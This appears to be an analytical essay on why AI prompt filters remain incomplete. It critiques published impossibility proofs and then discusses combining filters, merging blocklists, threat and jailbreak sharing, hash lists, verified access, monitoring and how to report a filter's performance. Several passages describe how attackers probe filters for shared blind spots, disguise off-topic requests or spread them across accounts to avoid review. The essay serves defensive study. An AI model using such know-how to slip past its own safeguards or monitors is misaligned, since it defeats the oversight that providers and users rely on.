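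Reading the model's internals changes the problem more, because Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model's architecture and weights. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover Anthropic's probe, which reuses the model's own computations. Once the model has decoded a hidden request, those computations may contain some trace of it, so the probe doesn't have to decode the request again. But no theorem guarantees that a probe will recognise the trace. Glukhov and colleagues, who also left such methods out of their proofs, expected reliable detection to be hard to guarantee.

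### The proof that NIST announced

The proof with the broadest claim is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), which extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI guardrails. NIST, where Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist, announced the paper in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". The trade press repeated the claim, including Help Net Security in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

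Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no fixed, consistent set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. A very short program can output "ab" a million times, but a program that outputs a million random letters probably can't be much shorter than the text itself, because it has to contain the letters in some form.

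Vassilev's central result, Theorem 2, uses a "checker" that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a valid proof. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take all the prompts that a policy blocks. There are infinitely many, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text.
2. Pick a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is one of the blocked prompts. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
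3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. Work out the length of this search program. Only the number n varies, and writing it down takes about log₂ n bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and n is one million, the total is about 10,020 bits.
5. Suppose the search succeeds. A program of 10,020 bits has then output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds.

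For large n, the statement is thus true for infinitely many blocked prompts, but the checker can't confirm it for any of them. This is essentially Chaitin's theorem, and it is sound as a result about program lengths. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy".

### Whether a missed prompt follows

That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The unprovable statement is about how far someone could compress x, and every x in the proof is a prompt that the policy already blocks. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

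Theorem 2 can apply to a filter that lets no harmful prompt through. A filter that blocks everything blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, and there are blocked prompts whose program length the checker can't establish. Such a filter is useless, but Theorem 2 doesn't require a filter to be useful, whereas Ball and colleagues' theorem requires it to accept innocent prompts.

Adding that condition wouldn't repair the argument. If the harmful prompts were exactly those that begin with the word "attack", a one-line filter would catch all of them and block no harmless ones. There would still be infinitely many blocked prompts, and the theorem about program lengths would still hold. Real harm is much harder to recognise, but the proof doesn't depend on that difficulty.

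Vassilev gives a more relevant example before the theorem, the statement that x is a prompt the policy deems unacceptable. If a statement of that kind had no proof, the filter might be unable to recognise some harmful prompts. But the theorem concerns the statement about program length. If a working filter blocks a prompt, running the filter proves that it does.

The limited length of real prompts raises another problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and a limit of one million tokens per prompt, the number of possible prompts is finite, at about 10^5,000,000. If every prompt has a correct label, a table of all the labels would be a complete filter. Nobody could build it, and Vassilev rightly notes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt. But a proof that no finite set of guardrails can work, even in principle, would have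 to rule out such a table.

Vassilev's Theorem 3 is meant to cover this finite case. Vassilev first considers the case where programs of n bits or fewer can output every blocked prompt. The statement about program length is then false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't confirm the statement, but a good checker shouldn't confirm a false statement.

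If some blocked prompt has no program that short, the proof repeats the earlier search and again lets n grow. But a program that contains a prompt and prints it is barely longer than the prompt. Once n is somewhat larger than the longest possible prompt, every prompt has a program that short, so there are no true statements of this kind for the checker to miss. For smaller n, the search program may be too long to produce a contradiction, because it includes the checker, which could contain a huge table of facts about individual prompts.

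Vassilev also observes that a policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts. This doesn't show that the rules leave gaps, because one rule can cover any number of prompts, and the rule "block everything" covers them all.

There seems to be no published rebuttal so far, but a supportive follow-up, Hasan's *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), gives a tidier version of the argument. It concerns the combined statement that a case complies with a policy and that the shortest program for outputting the case is longer than n bits. Hasan shows that, for large n, a fixed proof system can't prove this statement for any case, and concludes that no such system can certify all the compliant cases.

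The same gap remains, because the proof system may fail only on the part about program length. Suppose a policy bans digits in answers. Anyone can verify compliance by reading the answer, even if it is a million random letters. A proof system can therefore certify every compliant answer without proving anything about program length. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case, but this works only if the compliant cases have proofs the system can check.

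Unlike these two arguments, Pérez-Acle's work connects a failure to prove something with a failure to recognise safety. For any set of rules that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rules fail to approve. The program searches for its own approval and performs the forbidden action if it finds that approval. Being approved would therefore make the program unsafe, so the rules can't approve it. As a result, the program never performs the forbidden action and is safe.

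NIST's claim could still be true of useful filters. Vassilev lists many ways ambiguity helps attackers. For instance, a request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a criminal. Such examples are good reasons to expect gaps in any filter most people would find useful, but they are evidence about language and current systems and don't depend on Gödel's theorem.

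### Limits without a failure rate

No general method can guarantee that a prompt filter will catch every harmful prompt for every possible model if the filter uses much less computation than the model, has no access to the model's internals and must let innocent requests through. A filter that has to predict the behaviour of arbitrary programs faces a similar limit, and must sometimes make mistakes, give no answer or take about as long as running the program. Neither result shows that a particular chatbot's filter must miss an ordinary request for something harmful.

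The proofs also don't give a failure rate. Pérez-Acle's simulations show how much the worst case can differ from the typical one. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. But when Pérez-Acle wrote programs specifically to defeat particular checkers, every checker that stopped before the full time limit was wrong at all eight limits tested.

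These rates apply to small random programs and can't be transferred to prompts, but the contrast is relevant to denylists. The proofs don't distinguish a filter that misses one harmful prompt in a billion from one that misses half of them, since both are incomplete. They also don't show how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works. A deployed filter's miss rate and the time needed to get past it depend on who is attacking and how, so operators can only estimate them from tests and real traffic.

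## What can be done with filters that stay incomplete

A filter that misses some harmful requests can still be useful, and its operator can make the misses rarer or less damaging, for example by adding a second filter that makes different mistakes.

### Combining two filters

Suppose two filters each catch 90% of harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones. The operator can block a request when either filter flags it, which catches more harmful requests, or only when both do, which blocks fewer harmless ones.

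| How the filters' errors are related | Coverage if either can block | False positive rate if either can block | Coverage if both must flag | False positive rate if both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99% | 1.99% | 81% | 0.01% |
| Always on the same requests | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| Never on the same request | 100% | 2% | 80% | 0% |

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, 1% of harmful requests get past both filters (0.1 × 0.1), and so do 98.01% of harmless ones (0.99 × 0.99). If both filters miss the same harmful requests, the second catches none that the first missed.

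Disagreement between filters therefore helps when one catches what the other misses. Most real pairs probably fall between the first two rows. If the filters' verdicts on harmful requests have a kappa of 0.5, 5.5% of those requests get past both filters, and together the filters catch 94.5%. Adding the second filter then brings half the gain it would if their errors were independent.

Disagreement about harmless requests has no such benefit, and the false alarms add up. Ten independent filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests would together block 9.6% of them. An operator can limit this by blocking a request outright only when the filters agree that it is harmful, and sending disagreements to a person or a more capable classifier. In the first row, two filters disagree about 18% of harmful requests but only 2% of harmless ones, so harmful requests make up a much larger share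 of what the reviewer sees than of ordinary traffic.

The 99% figure also holds only if nobody is deliberately looking for the 1% of prompts that both filters miss. An attacker who can test prompts against both filters will look for those wordings and can reuse any they find.

### Merging blocklists without keeping all their mistakes

Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu, in *BLAG*, tested a selective way to merge blocklists. They collected 157 public lists of IP addresses over 11 months in 2016 and built a merged list for each network in three steps:

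1. Score every address on every list. An address that is still on a list scores 1, and after its removal the score falls over time. About 29% of removed addresses later returned to the same list, mostly within 30 days, so old entries still have some value.
2. Remove addresses that are probably legitimate. The network supplies a sample of addresses that it knows to be harmless. The system then works like a film recommender, with addresses in place of films and lists in place of viewers. If an unknown address has a similar pattern of listings to a known harmless one, the system drops it.
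3. Extend some entries to the surrounding block of 256 addresses, unless the block contains an address that is known or predicted to be harmless.

For the spam test, the malicious addresses came from mail sent to public throwaway inboxes, and the harmless ones came from the Gmail accounts of 37 volunteers.

| Blocklist | Spam sources caught | Legitimate senders wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Best single list | 4.7% or 8.9% (the paper gives both) | 0% |
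| All lists merged, with all past entries | 19.4% | 11% |
| BLAG without neighbouring addresses | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| All lists merged, with neighbouring addresses | 70.4% | 16.2% |
| BLAG with neighbouring addresses | 69.7% | 5% |

Selective merging removed nearly nine tenths of the false positives with almost no loss of coverage. The increase from 19% to 70% came from blocking whole neighbourhoods of addresses, which works because spammers cluster in badly run networks. Wrongly blocking 5% of legitimate senders would be too much for everyday email, but Ramanathan and colleagues designed the system for emergencies, when a network might otherwise have to drop far more.

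BLAG's results varied with the attack. It caught 56.1% of the devices infected with Mirai, a family of botnet malware, but only 6.4% of the machines that flooded one of the internet's root name servers. Blocking every address near a listed one would have caught only about 11% of those machines, because the lists had no entries near the rest. The data is a decade old, and paid lists might do better.

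Keyword lists could benefit from the same pruning. An operator could run a merged list on a sample of ordinary requests and delete the entries that mostly match harmless requests. The sample should come from the operator's own users, because a hospital and a games company would presumably delete different words. Ramanathan and colleagues found no list that produced false positives on all three networks.

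### Whether sharing helps

A company can merge only the lists it can get, so its coverage also depends on what others share. Phishing provides some of the clearest evidence that withholding data does harm. Banks hire take-down companies to remove fake sites, and in 2008 Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton found that these companies weren't sharing reports with one another. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, sites stayed up about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and two days longer on average when it learned late. The extra money at risk was $326 million a year, according to a rough model based on just two companies' data.

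A vice president of Cyveillance, a security company, objected in the comments that forcing the strongest firms to give away expensive data would drive them out of the business. This is a serious argument against compulsory free sharing, but it doesn't rule out paying for the data. Moore and Clayton thought the banks might be able to bring about the change because they pay the bills and would benefit most.

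Security vendors still share threat information unevenly. For *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem* (2026), Galloway, Chang and colleagues put traceable network addresses inside test files and tracked where they went. When vendors shared the information, someone almost always acted against the threat. But only 17% of vendors passed on what they found, although 67% ran the files to see what they did, according to Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026). SC Media reported that the test included 30 vendors, so 17% is about five companies.

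Some vendors also delayed sharing by hours or days. In the turnover model, if criminals use a domain for one day on average and defenders block it after six hours on average, coverage is 80%. If sharing adds 18 hours, coverage drops to 50%.

Shared entries may also be too specific. In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) collected about 6 million entries that ten public sources had shared in a standard format since 2014. Only 4.10% were duplicates across sources, so a second source adds mostly new entries. About 72% of the web addresses appeared in these sources on or before the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses with dozens of security scanners. Malware file signatures arrived much more slowly.

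However, more than 90% of the entries were malware signatures or web addresses, which attackers can easily change. Only 0.09% of the indicators came with a rule for detecting an attack. The sources shared an average of 2,063 different entries a day, while one testing institute records over 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. A single detection rule might cover thousands of those programs, but a file signature usually covers one. For 60% of the shared domains that Jin and colleagues checked, no VirusTotal scanner reported a problem. Some of these domains were probably listed by mistake and others were probably new discoveries, but the scan results don't show which are which.

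### A community that discarded its new finds

In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer project that more than 4,000 people joined in 2020 to publish a free blocklist of pandemic-related threats. Only 47 of the 738 people with access to the group for submitting indicators submitted any, and ten people made 90% of the contributions.

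The coalition first had volunteers check each submission by hand. To handle the volume, it later accepted domains automatically if at least ten of VirusTotal's 84 scanners flagged them. Only about 21 of those scanners detected more than 5% of the listed domains, so a new entry in effect needed roughly half of those 21 to flag it. Just 5.14% of user-submitted domains reached the list.

Requiring agreement from existing filters kept false positives low but lost much of the benefit of having many contributors. In a separate search of internet traffic records, Bouwman and colleagues found 610 pandemic-related domains flagged by at least ten scanners and 5,767 flagged by only four to ten. By July, only 2.6% of the domains that had appeared on the list contained a pandemic-related keyword. A list with this requirement can add little to existing filters, however many people contribute.

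The list did have some value. Registrars, registries or Google's browser warnings had already acted on 58.4% of its domains before they were listed, but on only 25.1% of the pandemic-related ones. Quad9, a free service that blocks malicious domains, apparently began using the list in May 2020. It then blocked nearly every domain on the list, up from as few as 30% before. We can't tell from this how many people the list protected. Of 250 newly listed domains that the researchers visited within four hours of listing, 71% were already unavailable.

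Agreement between lists also means less when one copies entries from another, and *Blacklist, do you copy?* (van der Velden, 2020) confirmed that some public domain lists do this.

### What AI companies share

AI companies now have a formal channel for this kind of exchange. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its executive director told a congressional hearing (Meserole (2026) gave the list in written testimony). All of its members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

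- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- worrying capabilities that a developer has found

The agreement is voluntary. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing, and said developers may also brief governments informally. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced they would use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked theft of their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

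Companies also publish some of what they find. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven OpenAI reports on misuse between February 2024 and June 2025, several of them about covert influence campaigns. Such reports show that a company has caught some people misusing its models, but they reach other companies too late to help against a jailbreak that is currently spreading.

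The agreement by itself doesn't show that any filter has improved. A good test would run each shared jailbreak against the other members' filters on the day it arrives and again a week later. Sharing is clearly useful if most of the jailbreaks work on the first day and few work a week later, but it adds little if most already fail on the first day.

Companies also need a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, and Anthropic is developing a draft severity scale with partner organisations to provide one. The scale has five levels, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below, and reviewers can raise a jailbreak's level if no quick repair exists. A jailbreak also counts as less dangerous while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This suggests that sharing a jailbreak's details adds risk, since each additional recipient could leak them.

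### Lists of known abuse images

Hash lists of child sexual abuse images come about as close as any blocklist to working as people hope. The same photographs circulate for years, so one entry can block thousands of uploads. People also have almost no legitimate reason to upload one. In many countries, companies get their entries from a few organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in the UK, whose staff examine each image. Companies that use the same list agree on what to block because they share a definition and a source, whereas the expensive vendors of malware indicators had only 2.5% of their file hashes in common.

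Almost any edit changes an ordinary file hash, so services use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when an image changes slightly. A simple version shrinks the image to an 8 × 8 grid and records whether each square is brighter or darker than average. The result is a 64-bit hash, and two images match if their hashes differ in only a few bits.

The number of differences a service allows works like a classifier's threshold. Suppose the service compares a billion harmless images with a million listed hashes, and all the hashes are random.

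| Differences allowed | Expected false matches |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00005 |
| Up to 4 bits | 37 |
| Up to 8 bits | about 280,000 |

Real photographs resemble each other more than random bits do, so this simple hash would do worse in practice. Deployed systems use longer hashes to reduce the problem.

Heavy cropping or mirroring can still prevent a perceptual hash from matching, and the list can't include an image that nobody has reported. Unreported images are a growing problem because an image generator produces a new picture each time. A service can use the number of matches to measure how much known material it has stopped, but can't tell from that number how much new material it has missed.

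An AI provider can use hash lists to check the images that users upload. A few things in text, such as a company's own passwords, are fixed in the same way as the images those lists cover, but requests for dangerous instructions are not.

### Letting through only what someone has approved

Where operators can't list the bad items, they can sometimes list the good ones or the people they trust.

| Approach | Whom it excludes | How it can fail |
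|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of programs or websites | Anyone with a legitimate need that nobody listed | An attacker misuses something on the list |
| Assistant for one purpose, such as banking questions | Customers with unusual questions | Someone disguises another request as a banking question |
| Verified access for professionals | Students, amateurs and small organisations that can't prove who they are | A verified person misuses the access, or someone steals their account |

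A classifier can restrict an assistant to one purpose only as well as it recognizes off-topic questions. If a bank builds its assistant on a general-purpose model, the model can still answer a question about poison whenever the classifier mistakes it for a question about loans. Replacing the model with a fixed set of written answers would remove that risk but make the assistant much less useful.

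Verified access provides information that a request doesn't contain. A security professional who has permission to break into a client's network may type exactly what a criminal would. According to Anthropic, the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. People with a legitimate defensive purpose can apply to the cybersecurity programme, according to Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and 5.5. Organisations already in it can use Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, but the programme doesn't yet include Opus 5.5. The life sciences programme gives verified organisations access to Claude's most capable models for internal research and development. A retired virologist or a student without a laboratory's backing would presumably find it hard to qualify.

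Verifying users can let a provider stop most criminal requests while turning away fewer legitimate ones. As an invented example, suppose a provider receives 10,000 requests for working exploits, 500 of them from criminals. Blocking everything stops all 500 but also turns away 9,500 legitimate requests. Now suppose verified users make 7,000 of the legitimate requests and, because of mistakes and stolen accounts, 10 of the criminal ones. If the provider allows only verified users' requests, it still stops 98% of the criminal requests and turns away 2,500 legitimate ones. The result depends mostly on how many criminals get verified, which outsiders can't easily check.

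### Catching misuse that the filter lets through

Anthropic's classifiers work alongside access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact. Monitoring can detect patterns that no single request reveals. Suppose a filter flags only half of an attacker's disguised requests, and the provider reviews any account with three or more flags. An attacker who makes 20 such requests has about a 0.02% chance of staying below three flags. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless requests, a harmless user who makes 1,000 requests has about a 1.4% chance of reaching three.

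This calculation assumes that one flag doesn't make the next more likely. In practice, a virologist may trigger the filter every day, so reviewers have to interpret the flags. Attackers can also spread their requests over many accounts, and a review comes too late if one answer gave them what they needed. The best evidence that this layer helps is that Claude's self-assessments found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

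Providers can also make failed attempts more expensive. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that some of its classifiers block before the model has written anything. Legitimate users pay for false alarms too, so the company charges only when the block comes from one of the classifiers with the lowest false positive rates.

Another layer limits what the model can do if a request gets past the filters. If an AI agent can read a customer's email but has no permission to send any, no wording of a prompt can make it send one, unless the permission system has a flaw. This guarantee is much firmer than a text filter's, but the restriction makes the agent less useful.

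Developers can also limit a model's knowledge by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. But a model that can search the web may find the same material there, and researchers lose the benefit of a model trained on it. A fallback is a more flexible limit because it sends flagged requests to a model that can do less with them. Anthropic judged Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biological research projects, so it gave Opus 5 looser biology safeguards. To test whether such limits reduce harm, a developer could compare how far people get on a dangerous task with each model.

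Fast repairs limit how often attackers can reuse a bypass. The phishing study is fairly direct evidence that speed matters, since sites came down days earlier when the right company knew about them. For repairs to be fast, outsiders need an easy way to report problems, including false alarms. Some owners of wrongly blocked domains had to join the COVID-19 coalition's chat group to ask for removal.

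### How to report a filter's performance

A provider that can't claim its filter is complete can still publish figures that let others judge it. Four measurements would cover most of what a customer or regulator needs.

| Measurement | What to publish with it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of stated attacks | The attacks, the testers' hours and whether they could adapt | A high score on attacks that were in the training data |
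| False positive rate on real traffic | The sample size, with separate rates for affected groups | A low average that hides a high rate for biologists |
| Time to fix | The median and slowest times from report to repair, and the number of open reports | Counting only the bypasses that the provider managed to fix |
| Agreement with independent filters | The cases that each filter caught alone | Filters that share training data or copy entries |

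Good filters make few errors, so measuring their error rates takes large samples. If none of 300 test attacks gets through, the true miss rate could still be about 1%, since a filter with that rate would pass the test 5% of the time. A false positive rate of 0.05% means an average of 2.5 false alarms in 5,000 conversations, which is too few to distinguish it reliably from a rate of 0.1%.

A ranking of false positive rates is much less useful than the rates themselves. Anthropic says its false positive rates in September 2026 were lowest for biology, research on frontier language models and attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. This implies that the rate for cybersecurity was higher, but a security company can't use it to work out how often its staff would be blocked.

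A report should also state what the filter is meant to block and why it blocked a particular item. Plonka and colleagues found that the domain lists they compared largely lacked both, which made it hard to evaluate one list against another. Without a stated policy, nobody can tell whether two filters disagree because one made a mistake or because their operators want to block different things.

Suppose filters A and B enforce the same policy and check the same 100,000 requests, and people then review everything that either one flagged. If the reviewers confirm a violation that only one filter flagged, the other missed it.

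| Flagged by | Requests | Harmful on review |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 120 | 100 |
| A only | 80 | 40 |
| B only | 60 | 30 |

Reviewers find 170 harmful requests among those flagged by filters A and B, and A caught 140 of them. If the reviewers were right, A caught at most 82% of the harmful requests in this traffic, and less if both filters missed any. The 30 requests that only B caught are also good training examples for A. After training A on them, the operator should measure its coverage again on new traffic, because it may still miss other harmful requests.
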